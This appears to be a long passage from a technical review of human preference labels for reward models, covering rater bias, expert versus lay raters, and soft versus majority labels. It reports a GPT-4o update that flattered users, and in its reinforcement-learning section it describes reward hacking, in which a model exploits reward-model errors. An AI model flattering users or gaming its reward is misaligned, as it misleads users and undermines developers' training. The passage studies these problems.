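Raters may also reward a response for agreeing with them. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* notes that reward models often give more weight to length or agreement with the user than to factual correctness, partly because raters have limited knowledge and cognitive biases. It adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how reliable a rater's judgement is likely to be. In a setting where raters were likely to err, this produced reward models that gave more weight to factual accuracy.

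In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the new version flattered users. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Users who tried the new version before its release seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

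Those ratings were of single answers, and they came from the people being flattered. Paid raters may be less susceptible to flattery because they usually judge answers to someone else's question. But checking whether users rated consistently would probably not have exposed the problem. People who enjoy flattery are likely to enjoy it again a week later, and if most users enjoy it, they will also agree with one another.

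## Comparisons of expert and lay raters

When lay raters share a bias, as users of the flattering version of GPT-4o may have, a developer may turn to people who know more about the subject.

Experts may agree with one another more often than lay raters do, pick the better response more often, or prefer a different response from the one lay raters prefer. A study can find any one of these without the others. For example, three physicists might all prefer a page-long answer about Rayleigh scattering when most lay raters prefer another answer, and still be wrong about which explanation an eight-year-old can repeat the next day.

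Expertise is most useful on misleading items. In the earlier example with one misleading pair in ten, the lay majority's choice was at most 90 percent likely to be better, however many lay raters voted. Suppose one expert also votes, and is right 80 percent of the time on both ordinary and misleading pairs. If the expert agrees with the lay majority, the probability that its choice is better rises from 90 to 97 percent. If the expert disagrees, it falls to 69 percent. A single vote can change the probability this much only because the expert does not share the lay raters' mistake, which a developer would have to establish.

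### Agreement among experts on empathic responses

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) uses 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. Three experts, three language models and a varying number of crowd workers (people who do short paid tasks online) rated the support on 21 questions, such as whether it validated the person's emotions. Two of the experts were senior professors of communication, and the third had trained with one of them. All three co-wrote the paper.

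On the typical question, two experts had a weighted kappa of 0.58. Kappa was 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts' median rating, but only 0.33 between the crowd's ratings and that median. The experts agreed well about visible behaviour, such as giving practical advice (0.77), and much less about whether a response conveyed understanding (0.29). Gemini's instructions included three examples from each dataset with the experts' scores, which gave it some help in matching them.

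The groups differed most strikingly over dismissive responses. In 48 percent of the conversations that the experts rated as dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought the response validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. In one conversation, the supporter wrote that "we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. Four crowd workers each read it differently, and only one called it dismissive.

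These conversations had a median of three crowd raters each, so the 48 percent is not the error rate of a single crowd worker. If each of three raters misread a dismissive response 20 percent of the time, at least one would misread it in 49 percent of cases, but a majority would in only 10 percent. The result suggests that individual crowd workers are less competent at this task than the experts, but it doesn't show that dismissive responses are misleading items.

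Crowd workers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. A rater who adds a point to every response still picks the same winner, but a rater who mistakes a dismissive remark for a supportive one may pick a different one.

Kumar and colleagues had no answer key, so their figures measure how closely others matched the experts, not how often the experts were right. The experts may have agreed partly because of their shared training.

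### Specialist raters in MultiPref and HelpSteer3

In MultiPref, two people with a relevant graduate degree and two crowd workers judged every pair of chatbot responses, so expert and lay judgments can be compared directly. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1 percent of pairs, so a degree in the subject evidently does not produce agreement.

Jha compared the groups on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other. The groups gave different labels on 23.6 percent of these pairs, counting a tie as a label, and named opposite winners on 9.2 percent.

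Chance could explain many of these reversals. Suppose experts and crowd workers came from one population in which 80 percent of people prefer the same response in each pair. With only two raters per group, both raters in a group would sometimes pick the less popular response. The groups would then choose opposite winners in 11 percent of the pairs where each group was unanimous. Jha also examined MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons judged by both the benchmark's authors and recruited experts. Those two groups chose opposite winners on 8.5 percent of 246 comparable items, although neither was a lay group. A sharper test would use the MultiPref pairs on which the four raters split two to two. If expertise made no difference, the two experts would agree with each other on a third of those pairs.

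Jha's tests of AI judges are better evidence of a systematic difference. Three judges, two from the Qwen family and one from Google, agreed with the crowd's majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts'. On pairs where the groups' labels differed, one Qwen judge matched the crowd 46 percent of the time and the experts 34 percent. If the groups differed only by chance, a judge should match each about equally often. Jha first blamed noisy labels for the gap, but withdrew that explanation because the gap was smallest for the most consistent judges. Whatever the cause, a developer who checks an AI judge against crowd votes would overestimate how well it matches experts.

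Expert and crowd votes ranked MultiPref's six chatbots in the same order. This is limited reassurance, because switching groups typically moved a chatbot's win rate by about two percentage points. Jha estimates that in a ranking of ten models spanning the same range of win rates, a shift of that size would change at least one model's position 86 percent of the time. MultiPref has no answer key either, so the reversals cannot be used to tell which group was more competent.

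NVIDIA hired specialists for parts of *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Raters of science and mathematics responses needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed work experience in software engineering. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.894 for science and mathematics, 0.897 for code and 0.896 for general requests, whose raters had no such requirement. These figures can't show whether specialists agree more, because NVIDIA calculated them after filtering out the largest disagreements and because the groups judged different requests.

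NVIDIA trained reward models on each group's labels and tested them on two benchmarks with known answers, JudgeBench and RM-Bench. RM-Bench varies whether the correct or the incorrect response is longer or has more formatting.

| Labels used in training | Correct program chosen (JudgeBench) | Correct response chosen when it is longer or more formatted (RM-Bench) | Correct response chosen when the wrong one is longer or more formatted (RM-Bench) |
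|---|---|---|---|
| General | 59.5% | 90.4% | 67.5% |
| Science and mathematics | 66.7% | 90.6% | 70.1% |
| Code | 54.8% | 94.0% | 52.2% |

The code model, trained on software engineers' votes, was the worst of the three at picking correct programs in JudgeBench. But JudgeBench has only 42 coding pairs, and the code model got just two more right than guessing would and two fewer than the general model. The RM-Bench results are clearer. There, the code model did barely better than chance when the wrong response looked more impressive.

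The engineers may have been competent. Their instructions asked them to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, and working programmers have good reason to value both. But a reward model trained on the combined verdict can learn to recognise well-presented code more readily than working code. It can then overrate a neat program with a hidden fault, even if the engineers who supplied its labels would have caught the fault.

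### Professionals who reverse the lay ranking

Some of the clearest reversals come from translation. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), crowd workers and professional translators used the same 0-to-6 scale to rate ten translations of the same news texts, some by machines and some by people. For Chinese to English, crowd workers ranked one machine system first (average score 5.11) and a human translator seventh (5.03). The professionals ranked that translator second (4.29) and the machine system seventh (3.98).

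The crowd workers also saw less difference between the versions. For English to German, their averages ran from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ran from 3.32 to 5.16. The crowd workers' averages also put the versions in a different order, which suggests that they shared a bias. Over more than a thousand passages, inattention alone should have narrowed the gaps between the averages without changing their order.

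The ratings of one German version suggest why professionals and crowd workers disagreed. Linguists had paraphrased an existing translation as freely as they could while keeping its meaning. The professionals rated this version above every machine translation, while crowd workers placed it fifth. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers favour literal translations because they are easy to check against the original. If so, they would tend to underrate translations that are accurate but free. Working in the field did not guarantee a better judgment, however, since a mixed group of researchers and translators had ranked the paraphrased version last in the translation competition that supplied the texts.

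A separate group of professionals marked each error and its severity instead of giving an overall score, and produced much the same ranking of systems. Their judgments of individual passages correlated at only about 0.5 with those of the other professionals. Professionals can therefore rank systems reliably even when their judgments of individual passages differ considerably.

Machine translation has improved since 2021, and its differences from human translation are harder to see. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) compared professional and AI translations of the openings of 15 recent novels. Readers could not reliably tell them apart, and favoured the human version by a statistically significant margin only when they read closely. Competence therefore depends on how people read as well as on who they are. Researchers still hire professionals for this work. In *What Does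 LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026), professional translators compared pairs of literary translations separately on accuracy, fluency, and style and terminology. Voting separately makes raters less likely to miss a mistranslation because the prose is smooth.

Trained writers and general readers had opposite preferences in a study of literary prose, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). Three AI models and writers from leading US graduate programmes imitated 50 well-known authors. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now well behind the best. Without knowing who wrote each excerpt, 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers chose the better one from each pair. The trained writers chose the AI text about 27 percent of the time and the general readers about 57 percent.

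The paper gives these results as odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82, which are easy to misread because each divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. When readers must choose one or the other, that ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. A ratio of 0.13 therefore corresponds to odds of about 0.36, or nearly three to one in favour of the human text, rather than the eight to one it would mean if read as ordinary odds.

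Majority voting makes the reversal look larger. A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reports that a majority of three experts preferred the human text in 82.7 percent of pairs, compared with 44.0 percent for a majority of five lay judges. If three readers each independently preferred the human text 73 percent of the time, a majority would prefer it in about 82 percent of pairs, so the expert figure is consistent with a much more moderate preference among individual experts.

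The two groups also gave different reasons. Lay judges praised writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. Experts discussed the narrator's point of view, the imagery and how sentences served the meaning, and they often criticised the same flaw independently. One lay judge complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for very long sentences. That complaint is a mistake if the judge is choosing the excerpt that sounds more like Wallace, but a matter of taste if the judge is choosing the one they enjoy more.

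The trained writers agreed moderately about quality (kappa = 0.41), while the general readers hardly agreed (0.08). A magazine editor may want to predict the trained writers' verdict. The developer of an app that writes bedtime stories may care more about the general readers, whose low agreement could reflect varied tastes as well as careless reading.

The reversal disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on each author's complete works. The trained writers then chose the AI text 58 percent of the time, and the general readers chose it 70 percent of the time. The trained writers had penalised text that an AI detector could recognise, partly because of its clichés, and fine-tuning removed most of those signs. A developer who had found that experts prefer human writing to ordinary chatbot prose would have been wrong to expect the same result for the fine-tuned model.

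### Testing who counts as an expert

Studies define expertise in many ways, and some rely on raters' own assessments of their skill. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) notes that translation researchers often relied on students and amateurs whose language skills were undefined or self-rated.

Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, tested such self-descriptions. Raters read Reddit comments and decided whether "they" referred to a group, one specific person or nobody in particular, as in "any expert worth their salt". Hartmann had already labelled the comments, and those labels agreed with a linguistics colleague's at a kappa of 0.83.

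| Raters | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers who said they had expertise in English language | 41 | 68.5% |
| Crowd workers without that expertise | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local students with high marks in linguistics | 7 | 80.8% |

Claiming expertise made no difference. The students did better than the crowd workers, even though English was a second language for all the students, but there were only seven of them and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). Two of the students had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which may have helped.

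Selecting raters with a few check questions can remove good raters along with bad ones. Hartmann excluded people who scored below chance on comments that required them to look up the surrounding discussion, then kept the more accurate half of the rest. The 20 people who remained averaged 78.5 percent, less than the seven students' average. Only two of the students were among the 20, though the other five must have averaged at least 75 percent.

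Taking the most common answer from the 48 students and self-described experts raised accuracy from an average of about 70 percent to 86.2 percent. If ten raters with 70 percent accuracy had made independent errors, split evenly between the two wrong categories, their most common answer would have been right about 96 percent of the time. The shortfall suggests that there must have been some comments that most readers got wrong.

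In a few cases the instructions were at fault. They classed "everyone" as plural, but many raters treated it as generic because it takes a singular verb or applies to all members of a group. Hartmann found their reasoning good enough to justify revising the categories. A majority of raters can therefore score poorly against an answer key even when their judgments are sensible.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean, doctoral students trained in political science, classified political texts from 14 published studies, and 165 crowd workers applied the same written rules. The crowd workers agreed with the students much less than recent language models did, but they disagreed more among themselves on the texts that divided the students. Lay disagreement can thus identify difficult items even when lay verdicts are unreliable. Clearer rules raised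 agreement among the trained coders, which suggests that some of their disagreement came from unclear rules rather than a lack of skill.

### Errors and professional tastes

Highly paid specialists also make mistakes on questions with a right answer. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images as well as text, paid subject experts $250 an hour. Three experts judged whether each answer was correct, and all three agreed only 61 percent of the time. If each answer was either correct or not, at least one expert was wrong on each of the other 39 percent, so at least 13 percent of all judgements were wrong. Unanimity rose to 75 percent under new instructions to look for omissions and concentrate on major errors. The minimum error rate then fell to about 8 percent, but the true rate could be higher because all three experts can make the same mistake.

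Experts differ in severity, too. Six professionals marked errors in Chinese-to-English translations for Freitag and colleagues. The strictest recorded 79 percent more error points than the most lenient, although each rated a similar amount of output from every system. A rater's general strictness largely cancels out when the same person judges both responses, but if different people score them, the better response may lose because it went to the stricter rater.

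Experts can also judge by the same shortcuts as lay raters. When the trained writers learned which AI excerpts they had preferred, many told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that they had lost confidence in their ability to recognise good writing. One worried that they had looked mainly for readability, which is close to what lay judges said they valued, and had chosen the easier text over the more original one.

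Even an accurate expert may be judging something other than what the user cares about. In one of the datasets that Kumar and colleagues studied, the people seeking support had rated the responses they received. The crowd's ratings matched theirs more closely than the experts' did on six of nine measures, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. The researchers suggest that crowd workers and support-seekers may both have been too generous out of politeness. If so, the experts' stricter scores would lower their weighted kappa with the support-seekers even where both groups ranked the responses the same way. Comparing pairs of responses would remove much of this effect. Until someone does that, the experts' higher agreement with one another is not a good reason to prefer their judgment of whether a response made somebody feel understood.

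For a question about a child's medicine, a pharmacist should check the dose, and the pharmacist's judgment should stand however many parents miss an error. But the pharmacist may prefer precise technical wording that a tired parent will misread. To find out which correct answer is easier to follow, the developer should ask parents or, better still, have them measure out the dose.

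## Training experiments with soft, hard and reliability-weighted labels

Raters' votes have to be converted into numbers before a reward model can train on them. Several research groups have trained otherwise identical models on soft labels (which preserve the split in votes), hard labels (which record only the majority choice) or labels weighted by rater reliability. Their results differ, partly because their tests measure different things. A test scored against human votes measures how well a model predicts the share of the population that would choose each answer, so it tends to favour soft labels. When the test has correct answers, hard labels may do as well or better.

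### Individual votes and vote shares have the same target

Training on each of the five votes for the sky-blue pair separately gives the same average loss as training on a soft label of 0.6, just as training on a hundred similar pairs with one vote each did. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves that the same holds on average if the training program draws one of the votes at random on each pass through the data. The push on the score difference is then 1 − p with probability 0.6 and −p with probability 0.4, which averages to 0.6 − p, the same as the push from the soft label.

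Soft labels and single votes differ only in noise. Once p reaches 0.6, the soft label stops changing the score difference, while single votes keep moving it up by 0.4 or down by 0.6. These moves cancel out over many passes. Their variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for this pair and zero for a unanimous one. A majority label changes the target from 0.6 to 1.

In their work on graded labels, Liu and colleagues state the general condition for a label to have the population share as its target: the label must be unbiased, meaning that its average value for a given pair equals that share. A vote from a randomly chosen person satisfies this condition, as does the vote share of a random panel. Labels with more than two values can too. For example, if 80 percent of people prefer A, a label that is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 (a tie) with probability 0.4 has the right average. Majority labels fail the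 condition, since a five-rater majority turns a share of 60 percent into an average label of 0.68.

Grades that describe the strength of a preference can also misstate how many people share it. Suppose 95 percent of people prefer the cover letter without the typo, but everyone calls the difference slight. If "slightly better" counts as 0.75, then 95 percent of the labels are 0.75 and the rest are 0.25, so the average is 0.725 instead of 0.95. Liu and colleagues propose that raters estimate how many people would agree with them, which would avoid this error.

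### When all the votes are better than the majority

When the number of pairs is limited, the kind of label can affect how quickly a model learns as well as what it eventually learns. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyses both effects in a simple statistical model. Each item has numerical features, such as the differences in length and technical vocabulary between two responses. A weighted sum of these features gives a score difference, and each of m raters votes independently with a probability that depends on that difference.

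The direction of the weights determines which response scores higher, and their size determines how far the predicted percentages are from 50. Doubling every weight leaves the rankings unchanged but makes the predictions more extreme. A model with the right direction can therefore pick the more popular response every time and still be badly wrong about the percentage of annotators who prefer it.

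If the assumed formula for the votes is correct, training on all the votes recovers both the direction and the size of the score difference between two responses. Training on majority labels recovers the direction but inflates the size, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of raters, m, for large panels. If 60 percent of the population prefers one response, the score difference is 0.41. With the same population, the majority of five raters chooses that response 68 percent of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 0.77, and the majority of 25 chooses it 85 percent of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 1.70.

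Training on majority labels also makes the estimated direction improve more slowly as the panel grows. When the features follow a normal distribution, quadrupling a large panel halves the typical error in the direction if the model trains on all the votes, but reduces it by only about 30 percent if the model trains on majorities. This is because a large panel gives the same majority label to a pair with a 60 percent share and one with a 90 percent share. Only pairs very close to an even split have uncertain majority labels that help the model estimate the direction, and there are fewer of these pairs as the panel grows.

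Keeping all the votes has less advantage over using majority labels when most pairs are nearly even, because taking the majority then usefully averages away noise. The advantage is larger when most pairs are easy. Majority labels may then be so consistent that some set of weights fits them perfectly, and increasing those weights always improves the fit, so training has no finite solution.

Cheng and colleagues also show that, without further information, developers cannot recover the share of people who prefer a response from a dataset that publishes only majority winners. Suppose a developer sees short responses win 68 percent of majority labels but does not know how many people voted on each pair. The population share preferring short responses could be 68 percent with one rater per pair or 60 percent with five, and collecting more majority labels will not distinguish the two.

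### When majority labels are more robust

The comparison changes if the assumed formula is wrong. Suppose a fifth of the raters vote at random. The expected vote share then levels off at 90 percent, while the Bradley-Terry curve continues towards 100. Training on all the votes therefore trades accuracy on pairs where the curve fits against accuracy on pairs where it does not. With a fixed number of pairs, adding raters per pair does not eliminate the resulting error in the learned direction, though adding pairs would reduce it.

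Taking the majority vote of a large panel removes most of the effect of random votes, because the careful raters usually decide the result. Cheng and colleagues prove that the direction estimated from majority labels keeps improving as panels grow, even when the formula assumed for the votes is wrong in fairly general ways. They see this as a reason to clean data when nobody can model the raters accurately. Estimating the voting curve from the data and then retraining on all the votes can also restore the faster improvement.

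This robustness depends on the strong assumptions that all raters share the same underlying scores and that each is more likely than not to choose the response those scores favour. These assumptions rule out groups with opposite tastes and misleading items. If 55 percent of people prefer a response that gives the wrong dose, a majority of 25 raters will choose it about 69 percent of the time. Majority labels then make the reward model more confident in the mistake.

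In experiments on two real datasets and one partly synthetic one, Cheng and colleagues found that models trained on all the votes had better-calibrated probabilities and made fewer classification errors than models trained only on the majority vote. They assume that the popular answer is the right one, so their theory cannot show which labels work better when the two differ.

### Training with only a few votes per item

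Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared the methods on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs that many people sorted into ten categories, such as cat and truck. They trained an image classifier on four fifths of the photographs and tested it on the rest. They mainly measured the cross-entropy between the classifier's probabilities and the distribution of human answers, where lower is better.

| Training labels | Mismatch with human answers | Accuracy | Calibration error |
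|---|---|---|---|
| Full vote shares | 0.510 | 86.9% | 1.9% |
| One vote drawn at random on each pass | 0.505 | 87.0% | 1.9% |
| Majority vote | 0.728 | 85.7% | 7.0% |

Vote shares and single votes gave nearly identical results, as the proof suggests. We should expect the large difference in the first column, because that test measures how well a classifier reproduces human votes. If many people mistake a blurred dog for a cat, a classifier scores better by assigning some probability to cat. Accuracy is a better measure of how well a classifier picks a single category, and majority labels did only slightly worse on it.

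With fewer votes, two methods with the same average target gave surprisingly different results. At five votes per photograph, the mismatch was 0.586 for soft labels and 0.560 for single votes redrawn on each pass; at ten, it was 0.579 and 0.549. All three single-vote procedures had a lower average mismatch than soft labels at 5, 10, 25 and 50 votes, but each comparison had only five pairs of training runs, too few for the differences to remain statistically significant after a standard correction for testing so many combinations.

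This is probably because the noise stops the classifier from fitting the sampled share too closely. Five votes may split three to two when the full split is 80 to 20, so learning the 60 percent exactly has little benefit. The improvement tended to be larger for photographs whose sampled votes were further from the full distribution. Redrawing the votes was essential. In the experiment with full vote distributions, keeping each drawn vote fixed for 50 passes raised the mismatch from 0.503 to 0.669.

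This result may not apply to reward models, even though preference datasets usually have few votes per pair. The image classifier was trained for 200 passes through the data, while developers usually train a reward model for only one or two. With one pass, drawing a single vote per pair would discard the others.

Liu and colleagues tested how much a model gains from more informative labels. They used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to calculate the probability that response A would win each comparison. They then trained small reward models on that exact probability, on labels with five or three possible values, or on a single random label of 0 or 1. They constructed all four kinds of label to have the same average.

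| Label | RewardBench accuracy, Llama 3.2 1B | RewardBench accuracy, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |
| Five possible values | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Three possible values | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Single 0 or 1 | 76.7% | 82.4% |

These results are compatible with the image experiment, where single votes and soft labels drew on the same collection of votes and the votes changed between passes. In this experiment, the exact probability contains information that a fixed 0 or 1 does not. A real vote share from three to five people would contain more information than the fixed label but less than the exact probability.

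The benefit may also be specific to these labels, which came from a 27-billion-parameter model that ranked first on RewardBench at the time. The small models were learning from a strong judge's probabilities, and a probability near 50 percent probably meant that the pair was difficult. A 60 percent vote share from people who miss factual errors might help them much less on a test with correct answers. The experiment also compared finer labels with single votes, not with majority labels.

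Liu and colleagues also varied the proportion of tied pairs while keeping the total number of pairs fixed. Replacing a quarter of the decided pairs with ties raised accuracy on the original kind of data from 92.2 to 93.4 percent for Llama and from 93.6 to 94.7 percent for Gemma. On RewardBench, the change was negligible for Llama and 1.7 points for Gemma. Ties also prevented very extreme predictions, so removing them can make a model's probabilities worse even if its rankings barely change.

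### Soft and hard labels from human preference votes

Gooding and Mansoor reported in 2023 that reward models for summaries were more accurate when their training data covered a range of agreement levels between raters. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reported gains from soft labels supplied by AI models. Fang and colleagues compared soft and hard labels more directly by training the same Bradley-Terry reward models on vote shares and on majority labels from MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. The "votes" in PersonalLLM come from ten reward models, while those in the other three datasets come from human raters.

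They tested each reward model on RewardBench and PPE-P. RewardBench measures how often the model scores the known better response higher. PPE-P, the human-preference part of Frick and colleagues' benchmark, measures how well the model predicts Chatbot Arena votes. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual vote of 0 or 1, so lower is better. The table gives results for three sizes of Llama model trained on MultiPref.

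| Model size and label | RewardBench accuracy | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, soft | 44.7% | 55.6% | 0.248 |
| 1B, hard | 58.6% | 56.2% | 0.288 |
| 3B, soft | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| 3B, hard | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| 8B, soft | 72.6% | 60.4% | 0.234 |
| 8B, hard | 69.0% | 59.9% | 0.275 |

Hard labels were better at finding the right answer and soft labels were better at predicting votes only at 3B. Hard labels did better on both accuracy measures at 1B, and soft labels did better on both at 8B. The smallest soft-label model did worse than guessing on RewardBench, so it may have learned very little from about 8,000 pairs. Fang and colleagues give no error bars for these results, and some of the reversals could come from differences between training runs.

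Results on the other datasets are also inconclusive. With HelpSteer3, soft labels beat hard ones on RewardBench by 4.3 points at 1B and 1.7 points at 3B. With HelpSteer2, hard labels were 1.3 points ahead at 1B, but soft labels were 2.0 points ahead at 8B. These results give a developer who needs to identify the better response no clear reason to prefer either kind of label.

The evidence on probabilities is more consistent. Predicting 50 percent for every PPE-P vote gives a Brier score of 0.25. All three models trained on MultiPref's majority labels did worse than that because they were overconfident, even though they picked the winning response more than half the time. All three soft-label models did slightly better than 0.25. We would expect this difference in a test on individual human votes, and it shows that majority labels are a poor choice for predicting population shares.

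Even the soft labels were slightly biased, because Fang and colleagues count each tie as half a vote for each side and then discard evenly split pairs. Suppose 60 percent of the population prefers A and four people vote without ties. Discarding the two-to-two panels raises A's average vote share from 0.60 to 0.65, while the average majority label for the remaining panels is 0.73. Keeping the even splits as labels of 0.5 would remove the bias in the soft labels.

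The choice between soft and hard labels also mattered less than adding information from a stronger judge. When Fang and colleagues added labels from a reward model called Skywork for their two quality thresholds, the RewardBench accuracy of the 3B model trained on MultiPref rose from 71.7 to 82.1 percent. Skywork scored 93.1 percent on the benchmark, so the gain may come largely from its ability to identify good responses, and only partly from modeling disagreement better.

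### What happens during reinforcement learning

Fang and colleagues then used the 3B reward models trained on MultiPref to select answers from a small language model and to train it. UltraRM-13B, a larger reward model, scored the results. In best-of-N selection, soft and hard labels performed similarly. In reinforcement learning, UltraRM's scores soon fell when the language model was trained with the hard-label reward model. Fang and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which the language model learns to exploit errors in its reward model.

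This happened even though the hard-label reward model had been 4.2 points more accurate on RewardBench. Reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-N selection, depends on the size of the score differences, and hard labels made these larger. Fang and colleagues list a single weight of 0.02 for the penalty on drifting from the original language model, so the penalty may have been weaker relative to the hard-label scores and caused some of the decline. Rescaling the scores before training would test this explanation.

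The result still matters in practice, because a developer who switches to majority labels without changing the penalty could have the same problem. But the experiment shows only which language model's answers UltraRM scored higher, not whether those answers were more often correct or more popular with people.

### Artificial noise and a known best answer

Wang (2025), in *ADPO*, tested labels against a known best answer using small neural networks and artificial data. Each problem had four options with known true rewards. Wang added random errors, reversed some labels or changed the data between training and testing, each at three levels of severity, and measured how much probability the trained network gave to the option with the highest true reward.

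Hard labels did better in 10 of the 12 settings when the networks trained without a reference model, but soft labels did better in 9 of the 12 when the networks trained relative to one. Wang summarises the results as seven wins for hard labels and five for soft ones, but that does not match the detailed scores for either training method.

The paper calls the method without a reference model "standard DPO", which is misleading because DPO normally measures changes relative to a reference model. The version with a reference model, in which soft labels usually outperformed hard ones, is closer to ordinary practice. However, that version had another advantage because its reference model had already trained briefly on clean data. The differences between its results with soft and hard labels were also small, at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

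Wang's soft labels came from applying the Bradley-Terry formula to noisy rewards, not from vote shares, so a single large error could produce a label close to 1. One rater's mistake would rarely make the votes of an independent panel so lopsided. The test also gave credit for putting more probability on the best option, even if 60 percent was the accurate population share. The results are therefore relevant to finding the best answer, but we can learn little from them about disagreements over taste.

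### Estimating reliability before training

Huang and colleagues applied the Dawid-Skene model to preference votes before training. They chose the most probable result for each pair, discarded the ties and gave every remaining pair a hard label with a weight, instead of using the posterior probabilities as labels.

To calculate the weight, they first find how the raters who expressed a preference split, counting each according to estimated reliability. They then calculate the entropy H of that split, which is 1 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous one. In the version that produced their main results, the weight is

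w = ½[1 + tanh(1 − H)].

If all raters are equally reliable, a three-to-two split has a weight of 0.51, a three-to-one split 0.59 and a unanimous vote 0.88. Training multiplies the pair's loss by this weight, w. In a Bradley-Terry model, the push to widen the reward gap then becomes w(1 − p), where p is the model's predicted probability that the majority's choice is better. This push is weaker for disputed pairs but, unlike the push from a soft label, it never reverses.

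Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval 2 also gives a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers. The next table gives the results for Llama trained with DPO on MultiPref.

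| Treatment of the votes | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Majority labels, least confident pairs removed | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Weights without Dawid-Skene labels | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Dawid-Skene labels without weights | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Dawid-Skene labels with weights | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

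Most of the improvement came from the Dawid-Skene labels. The weights added a little when used with them but almost nothing without them. The full procedure raised the length-controlled win rate in all 12 combinations of the two datasets, two language models and three training methods, and 8 of the increases were statistically significant. Results on Arena-Hard were less consistent. The score for Qwen trained with DPO on MultiPref fell from 78.2 to 77.1 percent, and its score with IPO also fell slightly.

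The largest gains were with SimPO, which sometimes worked very badly with majority labels. After SimPO training on HelpSteer2, Llama's ordinary AlpacaEval win rate was 12.3 percent with majority labels and 25.6 percent with the full procedure. Both were below the 31.6 percent it had before this training, so the full procedure reduced the damage but did not make the training worthwhile by this measure.

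It is harder to tell whether the gains came from knowing which raters to trust. Majority voting classed 12 percent of MultiPref pairs as ties, while the Dawid-Skene model classed 29 percent. For HelpSteer2, the figures were 12 and 32 percent. Huang and colleagues discarded all ties, so their method left fewer and probably clearer pairs for training. Removing the pairs on which raters reported the least confidence produced smaller gains, which suggests that simple filtering does not fully explain the result. A closer test would remove the pairs that the Dawid-Skene model classes as ties but keep the majority's winner for the rest.

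The HelpSteer2 results raise further doubt because the dataset does not identify its raters. Huang and colleagues treated everyone who supplied the first rating as one rater, everyone who supplied the second as another, and so on, which turned about 1,000 people into six artificial raters. A reliability estimate for "the fourth rating" therefore does not measure any particular person's reliability.

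Differences between these artificial raters may come from NVIDIA's practice of collecting two extra ratings when the first three were far apart. The fourth and fifth artificial raters gave the two responses more widely separated scores than the others did. If the ratings are stored in the order NVIDIA collected them, this could simply be because those two rated more disputed responses. The procedure's success on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that it can identify reliable people. It may work partly by removing close or confusing pairs.

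MultiPref identifies its 227 raters, whose average estimated reliability was 0.65. This figure is averaged over three possible answers, including ties, so a rater who guessed would score about 0.33, rather than the 0.50 expected with two answers. Huang and colleagues traced most of the very low scores to people who had rated only a few pairs, which makes those scores too uncertain to justify ignoring a rater.

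In these experiments, an AI judge decides which answers are better, and it may share biases with the raters or with the models it compares. The experiments also cover only two fairly small language models and train only a small set of added parameters. Huang and colleagues compare their method with majority labels, but not with soft labels from vote shares or with posterior labels that use the Dawid-Skene probabilities directly. Their results support cleaning the votes more carefully before training, but don't show which training target a developer should use after that.

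### Training AI judges to predict vote shares

When a developer wants to know how opinion divides, an AI judge can predict what share of the population prefers each response instead of choosing one. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges to do this in two ways, using 50,000 votes for each. In one version, they collected ten votes on each of 5,000 comparisons and trained the judge to state the resulting vote share. In the other, they collected one vote on each of 50,000 comparisons and used reinforcement learning.

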